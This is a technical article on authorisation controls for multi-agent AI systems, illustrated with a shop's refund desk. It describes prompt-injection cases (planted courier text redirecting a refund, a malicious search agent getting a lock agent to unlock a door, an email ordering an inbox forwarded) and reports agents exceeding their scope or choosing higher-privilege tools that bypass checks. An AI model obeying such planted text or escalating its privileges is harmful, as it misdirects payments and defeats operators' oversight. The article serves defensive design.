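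Write a grant as *G* = (*A*, *O*, *m*, *n*, *t*, *d*), where *A* is the set of permitted actions, *O* the set of orders, *m* the maximum amount, *n* the number of uses, *t* the expiry time and *d* the number of further times an agent may pass the authority on. A child grant *C* fits within its parent *P* if all of these hold:

*A_C* ⊆ *A_P*, *O_C* ⊆ *O_P*, *m_C* ≤ *m_P*, *n_C* ≤ *n_P*, *t_C* ≤ *t_P*, *d_C* ≤ *d_P* − 1.

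The table shows two requests the front agent might make on the refunds agent's behalf.

| | Front agent's grant | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay refund | Pay refund | Pay refund |
| Order | 4417 | 4417 | 4417 |
| Maximum | $80 | $40 | $30 |
| Uses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expires | 14:10 | 14:05 | 14:30 |
| May pass on | Once | No | No |
| Server's answer | | Issue | Refuse |

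The second request is for less money, but the server refuses it because the new grant would expire after its parent. A tighter limit in one field cannot make up for a looser one in another. Since every grant fits within the one before it, the last grant in a chain of any length also fits within the first.

When the refunds agent calls `pay_refund(order=4417, amount=40)` at 14:02, software in front of the payment service checks that the token is genuine, that it names the refunds agent, and that the order, amount and time are within the token's limits. If planted text leads the agent to request a refund for order 5120 instead, the check fails because the token doesn't cover that order.

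A subset check alone can't enforce the word "once". If the front agent makes the first request twice, each child grant fits within the parent, but together they allow two refunds. The server therefore has to keep a single counter for the original grant and record every payment made under it. Surapani and colleagues describe limiting the combined effect of separately authorised calls as one of the main unsolved problems in the field. A counter solves this for one refund, but it wouldn't stop an agent from combining harmless facts from several databases into a sensitive one.

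A strict one-use limit also has to allow for lost replies. If the payment succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, the refunds agent will probably try again. In the equivalent case, Vuppala's design returns the original tracking number when the same caller repeats an identical request. A repeated refund request would likewise return the first payment's reference without issuing a second payment.

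Narrowing also can't correct a first grant that was too wide. The kettle cost $40, yet the front agent could pass on the full $80 limit and satisfy every inequality. The shop would do better to have the server read the order and set the limit at $40 from the start. It still needs the check against the ledger when the refunds agent pays.

A grant can also remain valid after the reason for it has gone. If the customer writes at 14:03 to say the kettle is fine after all, the token still works until 14:05. In *SoK*, a review of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) attribute many attacks to permissions that stay fixed while the agent's trustworthiness changes. They prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will break a given set of permissions, and they conclude that fixed permissions cannot govern agents. The proof doesn't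 support so strong a conclusion, because the payment service can refuse a call for order 5120 when it arrives, without predicting what the agent will do. But fixed permissions aren't enough to distinguish a good use of a valid permission from a bad one. For that, the software has to look at the conversation.

### What the OAuth standards carry

OAuth 2.0 is the common standard for letting a program act on someone's behalf at another service without that person's password. The program presents a token, whose scope is usually a short list of words such as `refunds.write`. Two extensions, both Proposed Standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), cover much of the refund example.

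*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) lets a program exchange one token for another that suits the next service. The request includes a subject token, which identifies the person the request is made for, and optionally an actor token, which identifies the program that will act. If the request has only a subject token, the agent impersonates the customer, so the payment service cannot tell them apart. If it has both, the server can issue a token that names the customer as subject and the refunds agent as actor. The actor field can also include the front agent as an earlier actor. The customer's token can list in advance which programs may act for that customer.

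The standard leaves out several things that the refund desk needs:

- A server may issue a narrower token, but the standard doesn't require it to.
- The receiving service must ignore earlier actors when it decides on access. The payment service can log that the request came through the front agent, but it cannot make that a condition of paying.
- The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling the customer's session doesn't automatically cancel the refunds agent's token, which is a good reason to keep tokens short-lived. The one in the standard's main example lasts a minute.

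Ordinary scopes also have no place for an order number or an amount. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), or RFC 9396, adds a structured field for such details. Its own example authorises a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant. The refund grant could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "identifier": "order-4417",
  "maxAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "80.00"},
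  "maxUses": 1
}
```

The standard defines `type`, `actions` and `identifier`, and the shop would define the other two. The ten-minute limit goes in the token's ordinary expiry field. The server must reject a request with an unknown field, so if a developer misspells `maxAmount`, the server refuses the request instead of allowing an unlimited refund.

Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to compare two such requests, because each service decides what its fields mean. In one of their examples, permission to write includes permission to read, so a server that only compared the words would wrongly refuse a later read request from a client with write access. The shop therefore has to write the subset check itself, along with the counter. Vuppala says that neither of the two standards determines what a person may delegate. The organisation has to decide that, and the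 receiving system has to enforce it.

### Drafts written with agents in mind

Some Internet-Drafts propose ways to fill these gaps. Anyone may submit an individual draft, so its presence on the IETF's site doesn't mean the IETF supports it.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes six ways to preserve and verify a delegation path, some of which hide part of the path from the receiver. The draft dates from June and expires in December 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors across different kinds of token. That draft expires on 1 November 2026. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) would let programs look up which details a service expects in a Rich Authorization Request, which the two sides currently have to agree on separately.

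*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) comes closest to the refund example. The operator signs a statement of what the agent may do at the start of a session. Each delegation may only narrow those permissions. A gateway outside the agent's process checks every call and issues a signed receipt. The IETF's site lists this draft as expired.

Surapani and colleagues also point to macaroons, which are tokens that let a holder add restrictions before passing them on. With a macaroon, the front agent could cut $80 to $40 without going back to the server. The payment service would still have to interpret each restriction, which requires the kind of shared vocabulary the drafts are meant to establish. A shop building now can rely on the two published standards and write the missing checks in its own code, though it would have to redo some of that work if one of the drafts succeeds.

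### Tracing how one agent influences another

A narrow token limits what the refunds agent can do once it has a task, but doesn't show where the task came from. Ji and colleagues built a system called SEAgent to track that. They started with an attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together. In the attack, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside source, with hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before every search. The search agent has no tool for unlocking doors, but the lock agent does, and it follows the request. The attack also worked on two other frameworks, and text planted in a search result could trigger it even when the search agent wasn't malicious.

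SEAgent monitors every round, from a user's message to the final reply, and builds a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Developers label each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, how private its results are, and whether those results are trustworthy. Agents and databases get similar but shorter labels. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the graph against a list of rules. One rule denies any call to a tool above low sensitivity if an unverified agent appears earlier on the path. In the attack, the path runs from the search agent to the lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the call. A rule can also leave the decision to the user.

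Clearing the graph between rounds could erase the record of where planted text came from. SEAgent also clears the agents' contexts and stores past messages and tool results, with their origins, in a separate memory. If an old result becomes relevant again, the software restores both its text and its links in the graph.

Ji and colleagues tested the rules on two sets of simulated attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. They labelled InjecAgent with a language model and corrected the labels by hand. On InjecAgent, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 7% to 50% of the time for most kinds of tool result or database entry containing the attack text, and 80% of the time for the worst kind. On AgentDojo, 39% of attacks succeeded overall. With SEAgent, no attack succeeded on either set. These tests involved only single agents. Their only evidence on attacks between agents is the smart-lock case,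 because they found no large benchmark for such attacks.

SEAgent's effect on ordinary use was mixed. It wrongly blocked two of 214 harmless tasks that the researchers had condensed into single requests. Both times, the agent had read Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", before trying to book an appointment or save health data. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so that would reopen the route the rule was meant to close. With the memory switched on, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68% overall, but from 74% to 50% on tasks needing two tools.

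The researchers also ran SEAgent on travel tasks with nine agents and mortgage tasks with five. Its completion rate was slightly higher than the unprotected system's on travel tasks and about 11 percentage points higher on mortgage tasks, and its policy checks took a few thousandths of a second. However, the researchers switched off labelling and enforcement for these runs because the tools were simulated, so the results don't show how often SEAgent would wrongly deny actions in a multi-agent system.

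Judging by the refund desk example, the rate could be high. One of SEAgent's rules denies a sensitive write if unfiltered information from outside appears earlier on the path. The courier's record is unfiltered outside information, and `pay_refund` is a sensitive write. If the desk looked up the delivery and paid in the same round, the rule would block the genuine refund for the cracked kettle. The graph records that the courier's text could have influenced the payment, but not whether it did. The shop would have to make an exception for payments that match the customer's own request, or ask someone each time.

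SEAgent also allows any call that no rule matches, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. A call can therefore get through because its tool is mislabeled or because nobody anticipated its route. A narrow token denies anything it doesn't explicitly permit, so the two controls work well together. The token limits the refund to order 4417, and the graph shows whether an outsider's text helped to prompt the refund.

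### How organisations give agents access now

The most detailed figures come from companies that sell access controls, which benefit from finding a problem. In September 2026, Delinea published a survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees in eight countries. It found that 99.7% had a written policy on what data AI may access, but only about half checked access against it in real time. In the same survey, 87% said that an AI tool or agent had exceeded its intended scope in the past year, and only 36% could always trace sensitive access to the person who authorised it. Help Net Security's report on the survey adds that 42% had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when its session ended.

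Cequence Security found an even larger gap between belief and practice. In its survey, 94% of leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but 33% gave agents least-privilege access. Only 34% checked an agent's authority at the moment it acted.

The surveys' results differ on some basic points. Cequence Security's figure of 34% is well below Delinea's figure of half for what sounds like the same practice. According to Clubic, Delinea found that agents act with the launching user's rights in half of cases, while the Cloud Security Alliance found agents using a human's identity at 31% of organisations. The samples and questions differ, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for organisations in general. In all the surveys, written rules appear to be more common than enforcement.

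Lack of tools may explain part of this. In an earlier survey, from March 2026, Delinea found that 59% of organisations had no workable alternative to permanent privileged access for agents and other software accounts. Setting up authentication and credentials for a typical agent also takes one to ten days of engineering work at 43% of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey. For the refund desk's four agents, that would be 4 to 40 days, which makes a single shared account tempting.

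## Writing permission rules for tool calls

A token can carry the limits of one refund, but somebody first has to set those limits and write them in a form that software can apply. A policy is a written rule that software uses to allow, deny or hold an action. An enforcement point is where the software applies the policy and can still stop the action.

### From the tool to the amount

The simplest policy for the refunds agent lets it call `pay_refund`, which the other three agents cannot do. Under this policy, it can pay any amount on any order. Each condition the shop adds rules out another kind of bad payment, but also requires the software to get another fact from a trusted source. Each row in this table adds a condition to the row above.

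| The refunds agent may call `pay_refund`... | Fact the software needs | Bad payment it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| ...without further conditions | Which agent is calling | $5,000 on anyone's order |
| ...for at most $80 | The amount in the call | $80 on a stranger's order |
| ...on the logged-in customer's own order | The login session and the order database | $80 on a $40 kettle |
| ...up to the order's price | The price in the order database | Two refunds of $25 on the same kettle |
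| ...minus any earlier refunds | The payment ledger | $40 on a kettle that isn't cracked |

According to Surapani and colleagues, the access controls that AWS, Google and Microsoft offer for agents roughly match the first row. They limit which tools or services an agent can use, but the agent's credential doesn't show whose task justifies a particular call. The gap in the last row is different because the customer is allowed to claim a refund on this order, so the shop either asks for a photograph of the crack or accepts some losses.

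A policy can narrow more than a tool call's arguments. Surapani and colleagues also list the tools available to an agent, whether the current step needs the tool, how much data the tool returns to the model, and how much authority one agent passes to another. For example, `read_payments` could return the total already refunded but not the customer's card number.

### The refunds agent's policy

The full policy for the refunds agent fits in a few lines of pseudocode. `ALLOW` and `DENY` each end the check.

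```
decide(agent, tool, args, session):

    if any step below fails or times out: DENY

    if agent is refunds_agent and tool is read_payments:
        if orders[args.order].customer == session.customer: ALLOW

    if agent is refunds_agent and tool is pay_refund:
        order     = orders[args.order]
        remaining = order.price - ledger.refunded(args.order)

        if order.customer == session.customer
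           and args.amount is an ordinary number
           and 0 < args.amount <= remaining
           and args.amount <= 80:
            ALLOW

    DENY
```

The last line makes denial the default, so a new tool won't work until someone writes a rule for it.

Suppose customer 208 has logged in and the refunds agent makes three calls. For the third call, suppose also that the shop refunded $25 on the kettle the day before, instead of the full price.

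| Call | Order belongs to | Left to refund | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pay_refund(order=4417, amount=40)` | Customer 208 | $40 | Allow |
| `pay_refund(order=5120, amount=40)` | Customer 351 | $65 | Deny, because the order is someone else's |
| `pay_refund(order=4417, amount=25)` | Customer 208 | $15 | Deny, because $25 is more than remains |

Planted text in a courier's note might have caused the second call, but such text can change only the call. The check compares the order's owner, which comes from the database, with the customer's number, which comes from the login. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) requires that no part of a policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the front agent could write the customer's number into the session, planted text could change both sides of the comparison and the check would pass.

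The exact wording of a rule can also change what it lets through. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's own policy checker allowed a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers use for undefined results. NaN is neither over $80 nor between zero and $80, so a rule that denies amounts over $80 lets it through, while a rule that allows only amounts between zero and $80 stops it.

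The software must also keep the customer's order locked from when it reads the ledger until it pays. Otherwise, if two identical calls arrived together, the software would find $40 left for both, and the shop would pay $80. The policy does not cover the customer's consent in turn 3, because a rule about consent depends on the conversation so far.

### Progent: rules that a model drafts

The shop can write this policy once because the refunds agent does one job, but a general assistant's task changes with every request. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the rules for each task and ordinary code to enforce them. They revised the design in May 2026.

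A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. A rule for the cracked kettle might be:

```
allow pay_refund when { order == 4417 and amount <= 40 }
```

Conditions can compare an argument with a fixed value, look for it in a list, check the length of an array or match a text pattern. When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold and, unlike SEAgent, blocks the call if none do. After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. In the tests, it returned the error message.

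Progent's conditions can't look up information, such as who owns an order or how much the shop has already refunded, so the rule itself has to contain the order number, and each refund needs a new rule. The model supplies these rules at the start of a task and revises them as the agent gets more information.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" requests. The policy changes as follows:

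1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes to allow the tools for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting there.
3. The agent learns that the Slack name is `alice`, and the model limits Slack messages to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains planted text telling the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this fools the model, it proposes to allow `send_email`.

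Steps 2 and 4 add permissions, while step 3 only removes them. Progent distinguishes these cases with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A proposed policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and otherwise it is an expansion. The solver searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not.

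Suppose the current rule allows refunds of up to $40 on order 4417. If the model proposes a limit of $30, the solver looks for an amount that is at most $30 but more than $40. It finds none, so the new rule takes effect automatically. If the model proposes $80, the new rule would allow a $60 refund that the current one doesn't, so the change needs approval. As with delegated grants, a rule that lowered the limit to $30 but added order 5120 would still need approval. The set of allowed calls can therefore shrink but never grow between approvals, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

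The solver can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate. In the example, it flags both the useful change in step 2 and the harmful one in step 4, and an approver decides whether to accept each one. The approver can be a person, a list of tools for which expansions are acceptable, or a setting that accepts or rejects every expansion.

Progent has two further safeguards. Before reading a tool's result, which may contain planted text, the model decides whether the result could justify changing the policy. An organisation can also write fixed rules that take precedence over anything the model drafts. For example, the shop could forbid refunds over $80, and no later update could lift the limit.

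### What the tests of Progent show

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated attacks that plant text in tool results. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten scenarios and five attack templates. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes.

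| Benchmark | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent | Reported utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Maintained, with and without attacks |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Comparable to the unprotected agent's |

GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. For AgentDojo, the researchers also allowed harmless read-only tools in advance. The approver accepted every expansion, to simulate a careless user.

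That is a demanding test of the rules, but it also means the solver blocked nothing. The low attack rates are therefore evidence for the drafted rules and the code that applied them, but provide little evidence about monotonic confinement. Most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before it read any outside text. When Shi and colleagues switched updates off on AgentDojo, this first policy alone cut attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%.

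Rejecting every expansion gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings, and human review reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, but if each of the refund desk's 10,000 daily conversations produced one update, reviewers would still receive 600 approval requests a day.

Shi and colleagues also compared Progent with a filter in which a model picks the tools for a task and the software removes the rest. The filter let more attacks through and completed fewer tasks. They attribute this to the filter ignoring the arguments of a tool call, so that it can only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it. The comparison supports writing rules about argument values, although Progent also revised its rules during the task and the filter did not.

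Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have identified the attackers' tools without being told which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to zero.

Progent's main assumption is that the user's request is honest, and it drafts the first policy from that request. This suits an assistant working for its owner, but not the refund desk, where the user is a customer who may be trying to get money by deceit. If she asks for a refund on order 5120, a policy drafted from her request could allow it even if the order belongs to someone else. A handwritten rule that looks up the order's owner is safer here.

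Shi and colleagues also tested a system with a coordinator and six specialist agents, where Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They applied a single policy to all seven agents because the agents served the same user. Progent can give each agent its own policy, but this experiment doesn't show how much protection separate policies would add.

### Rules that an operator writes

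ScopeGate, the checker that Mellafe Zuvic built, uses no model. The operator lists the permitted tools and the approved values for certain arguments, and sets a maximum for each payment. Some tools also require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. ScopeGate denies any call that fails one of these checks.

In one test, a simulated hijacked model tried to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, carried out the change in a mock payment system. ScopeGate denied the same call because the account wasn't on the approved list. It also denied all 48 calls that Mellafe Zuvic designed to get past it, though attackers who adapt to a defence are a harder test. It denied none of ten legitimate calls, but a checker that blocked one legitimate call in ten would get the same result about a third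 of the time.

At the refund desk, the approved values for `order` could be the customer's own orders, which the software would load from the database at login. But ScopeGate compares each payment only with a fixed maximum, so it would allow two $25 refunds on the $40 kettle if each had its own key. The shop would have to add the ledger check.

Three other designs restrict different things. AgentBound applies its policies to MCP servers, which often run with broad access to the computer that hosts them. According to Surapani and colleagues, it does so without changes to the servers. AC4A arranges an application's resources in a hierarchy and limits an agent to particular APIs or parts of a web page, as Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe. That would suit an agent that works through a browser. MiniScope derives hierarchies of permissions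 and limits the agent to what its task needs, according to Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*

The choice between ScopeGate and Progent depends mainly on how predictable the work is. Planted text can't alter an operator's list, but the operator has to foresee every legitimate use. A model can write rules for a task nobody foresaw, but those rules may be wrong if it misreads the request. For predictable work such as refunds, the operator should write the rules. A general assistant needs a method like Progent's, with handwritten limits on the actions that could do the most harm.

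### Six places to put the check

The same policy can be stronger or weaker depending on where the software applies it. Surapani and colleagues compare six places to apply it, from the model to the service that carries out the action.

| Placement | At the refund desk | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Code that inspects each call the model writes | Tool name and arguments | Calls can go around it |
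| In the software that runs the agents | The loop that passes work from the front agent to the refunds agent | The task, the current step and the agents involved | Works only within one framework |
| Around the tool | A wrapper on `pay_refund` | Tool name and arguments | Misses hidden side effects of the tool |
| In front of the tool's server | A gateway to the payment service | The operation, the order and the token | May lack the task and the source of the request |
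| In the operating system | A sandbox around the refunds agent | Files, network connections and processes | Can't tell a proper refund from an improper one |
| At the service itself | The payment company's own checks | The operation and the credential | Often receives only the shop's credential |

A check near the model has more information about the task but less power to stop an action. In the cracked-kettle case, the software that runs the agents has the whole conversation, so it can confirm that the customer asked for this refund. But a developer's script that calls the payment service directly bypasses that software. The payment company's check applies to every payment, including the script's. It can refuse to refund more than the original charge, but it cannot determine what the customer asked for.

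Surapani and colleagues recommend combining several placements. For the refund desk, the gateway is the best place for the main policy, as long as only the gateway holds the credential for making payments. Every payment must then pass through it, whichever agent or script requests it. The gateway can look up the customer from the login session, the order's owner and price from the order database, and earlier refunds from the ledger. A second check in the software that runs the agents can cover facts that exist only in the conversation. Surapani and colleagues rate the delay at every placement as low or moderate but give no measurements.

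### Why correct rules are hard to write

The refund policy above wrongly denies some legitimate refunds. If the customer paid $5 for postage, the policy denies a refund of $45, because it counts only the price of the goods. It also denies a claim from someone who received the kettle as a gift and logs in with her own account. If such cases made up 1% of 10,000 refunds a day, the policy would block 100 legitimate refunds daily. The shop can easily include postage. To accept claims on gifts, it would need other proof, such as a gift receipt, because the rule exists to prevent paying people who don't own the order.

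Permission rules are even harder to write for agents with open-ended tasks. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy allows the agent only to open that issue and write in its comment box. But the user's request doesn't mention the comment box, so software has to work out the permission from an incomplete description.

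Many developers write rules only in the agent's instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) studied 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which hold developers' instructions for the coding agent Claude Code. A search for words such as "must" and "never" found 4,661 possible rules. A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and looked for a built-in control in Claude Code that could enforce each one. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180.

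Between 4% and 16% of the security rules had a matching control, depending on what counts as a match. Under the strictest standard, 4.4% of the rules had a control that covered the whole rule, including its conditions and any approval it required.

Claude Code can enforce the rule "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command. It has no built-in way to enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because its permission rules match commands and file paths and don't inspect the contents of a file. A developer can't tell from the wording or the file which of these rules is backed by a control. A rule that the agent may refund only the customer's own orders would also have no built-in control. It depends on a fact in a database, so the shop has to supply code to check it.

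The figures don't measure how many projects are unprotected, because Yan didn't count checks that teams had added themselves, and developers may never have switched on an existing control. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and most of the projects were small and recent. In a second collection of files, the language model matched 25% of the rules to built-in controls, compared with 17% in the first, so most rules in both collections had no matching control.

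### What frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised. A developer who moves a rule into code may wrongly assume that the toolkit already does some of this checking.

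LangChain, for example, finds the tool by the name the model wrote, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. Stripe's toolkit limits the types of action available, and the merchant can restrict the key the toolkit uses. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on the amount, customer and payment reference that the model supplied. These defaults cover only the first row of the table of refund rules.

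The finding concerns defaults, and developers can add the missing check to all three. Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine Stripe's own servers, which may check more. The study also promotes its author's alternative, but anyone can verify the result in the public code.

The missing check matters more with cheaper models. In a companion test by the same author, 12 low-cost models attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 leading models. A business with heavy traffic, like the refund desk, has a reason to choose cheaper models.

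### When a weaker tool would do

Even when the rules are correct, an agent may pick the more powerful of two permitted tools that can both do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests for this in 544 scenarios. Each has three ordinary tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system, while one of the higher-privilege tools writes directly to the database and bypasses that system's checks.

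The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error and the second succeeds, so an agent never needs a powerful tool if it retries. Parkinson and colleagues ran all the scenarios on eight models in October 2026. Without any guidance, the models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 1.5% to 63% of scenarios. Most of this early use was a reaction to the errors. When every tool worked the first time, two of the models with the highest rates chose a powerful tool in 6% and 8% of scenarios.

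The researchers then added a note to each tool's description giving its access type and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared these notes with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same privilege level after an error. The table shows how often the five larger models used a powerful tool at any point.

| Model | No guidance | Privilege shown | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
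| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 77% | 69% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77% | 73% | 54% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 63% | 71% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 6% | 2% | 3% |

Showing the privilege looked more effective on the benchmark's own measure, which counts the use of a powerful tool only if the agent hasn't yet tried all the ordinary ones. It cut Qwen3.5's rate from 38% to 19%, but the model often tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. The notes mostly delayed the choice, whereas the instruction was to retry, as the task required. The content of the privilege notes did matter, since a control note giving each tool's response time didn't reduce the problem in any model.

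Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low rate, but without guidance it also completed only 20% of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Qwen3.5 completed 96%, but only 19% without using a powerful tool. That share rose to 51% with both kinds of guidance.

Training has helped only a little so far. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that a model chose excessive privilege on ToolPrivBench in 45.2% of cases before training and 45.0% after. With an instruction about privilege, the rate fell from 41.2% before training to 37.9% after, so training made the model more responsive to the instruction.

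Removing the agent's access to the powerful tool is more reliable. Suppose a developer had given the refunds agent `adjust_ledger`, which edits payment records directly, to fix occasional errors. If `pay_refund` timed out, the agent might use `adjust_ledger` to mark the refund as paid, and the customer would never receive the money. The refund policy would deny this call because it has no rule for `adjust_ledger`.

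The wording of a denial can also affect what the agent does next. Progent's standard error message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments, which helps it finish a legitimate task. But an agent that responds to errors by choosing a stronger tool may do the same after a denial. ToolPrivBench used temporary errors, so it doesn't measure how often this happens after denials. For `pay_refund`, a safer message would tell the agent to stop and pass the case to the shop's staff.

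## Changing permissions as the conversation proceeds

The refund policy checks each payment against the order database and the ledger. It leaves out the customer's consent, which exists only in the conversation and can change from one turn to the next. Suppose the refunds agent makes the same call, `pay_refund(order=4417, amount=40)`, at four different moments:

| When the agent makes the call | Right decision | Reason |
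|---|---|---|
| After the front agent offers a refund, before the customer replies | Deny | She may want a new kettle instead |
| After she writes "yes, refund it" | Allow | She has agreed, and the ledger shows no earlier refund |
| After she writes that the kettle is fine after all | Deny | She has withdrawn her consent |
| After the shop has paid | Deny | Nothing remains to refund |

The agent, tool, order and amount are the same in all four rows, so a rule based only on the call has to allow all four calls or none.

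### A check with three inputs

A checker that can separate these cases is a function of three things:

*D*(*a*, *s*, *H*) ∈ {allow, hold, deny}.

Here *a* is the proposed call, *s* is the trusted state (the login, the order database, the ledger) and *H* is the history of earlier events, such as the customer's reply in turn 3. The rule stays the same throughout the conversation, but its result changes as *s* and *H* change. In Progent, by contrast, a model rewrites the rules as the task goes on.

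As with the refund policy, the state and the history must not come from a model's output. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker built this way. Before each decision, the checker takes a snapshot of the database and consults a journal of earlier events. It never counts text in a tool's result as evidence, so a courier's written claim that the customer has approved a payment doesn't affect the decision.

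### Limits that add up

Suppose the shop raises its limit for a single refund from $80 to $100. A customer who resells coffee grinders has forty orders at $95 each and asks for a refund on every one. She owns the orders, each refund equals the price, and the ledger shows no earlier refunds, so all forty calls pass the checks. The shop pays out $3,800 without staff reviewing the case.

A limit of $150 a conversation stops the second payment. If *R* is the total already refunded and *m* is the amount in the call, the rule is

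*R* + *m* ≤ 150.

The first call gives 0 + 95 = 95 and passes. The second gives 95 + 95 = 190 and fails.

The rule depends on what the counter for *R* belongs to, because anyone who can start a new counter can start again from zero.

| The counter belongs to | How to get round it | Paid on the forty orders |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy of the refunds agent | Start a new copy for each refund | $3,800 |
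| One conversation | Open forty conversations | $3,800 |
| One customer account, over 30 days | Wait a month or use another account | $95 in the first month |

A counter can be reset even without an attacker, because some systems start a fresh specialist every time the front agent delegates a task, which would clear any counter kept inside the specialist. The counter should therefore be tied to whoever receives the money and shared across all agents, sessions and delegated tokens. Since people can open several accounts, the shop could also keep a counter for each payment card and one for the whole desk. LEANGUARD's rules can be restricted to past events that share a principal, a conversation or a resource such as an order, within a set period.

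Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing approvals, and the number of times each has been used, outside the prompt, because a retry or rollback can shorten or replay the conversation. LEANGUARD records a reservation before the tool runs to stop two simultaneous payments from both passing. If the payment service never confirms the outcome of a $95 payment, the reservation stays and the $95 still counts towards the limit until someone checks what happened.

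A cumulative limit will also affect honest customers. Someone who returns two faulty $95 grinders in one conversation would get her money back for only one. The shop would do better to hold such cases for staff to review than to deny them.

### Rules about past events

A LEANGUARD policy has three kinds of rule. A permit puts a call in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks the call whatever else is true. In plain pseudocode, the refund desk's rules might be:

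```
permit   pay_refund when agent is refunds_agent

require  orders[args.order].customer == session.customer

require  (customer has not withdrawn)
         SINCE (customer confirmed args.order and args.amount)

require  refunded_last_30_days(session.customer) + args.amount <= 150

forbid   pay_refund when the customer's bank has already
         reversed the charge
```

The software allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and no check ends in an error. It therefore denies the call if the order record is missing.

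`SINCE` is one of three operators for checking past events. It requires a condition to have held continuously since some earlier event, and the rule uses it to distinguish the second row of the opening table from the third. `ONCE` requires that an event happened earlier, and `PREVIOUS` concerns the most recent relevant event.

Sankar and colleagues wrote the checker in Lean 4, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. They defined the rules separately in mathematical terms and proved that, for every possible history, the checker allows a call exactly when the call satisfies that definition. Lean verifies the proofs when developers build the policy, so the agent doesn't wait for a proof at each call.

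The proof assumes that the policy expresses what the business wants, that the snapshot matches the real database, and that every call with consequences goes through the checker. For these tests, a model drafted the policy rules and the researchers corrected them by hand. The proof doesn't cover the step from free conversation to a record of consent, such as the step from "yes, refund it" to a journal entry at the refund desk. In some of the experiments, a model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect evidence of consent.

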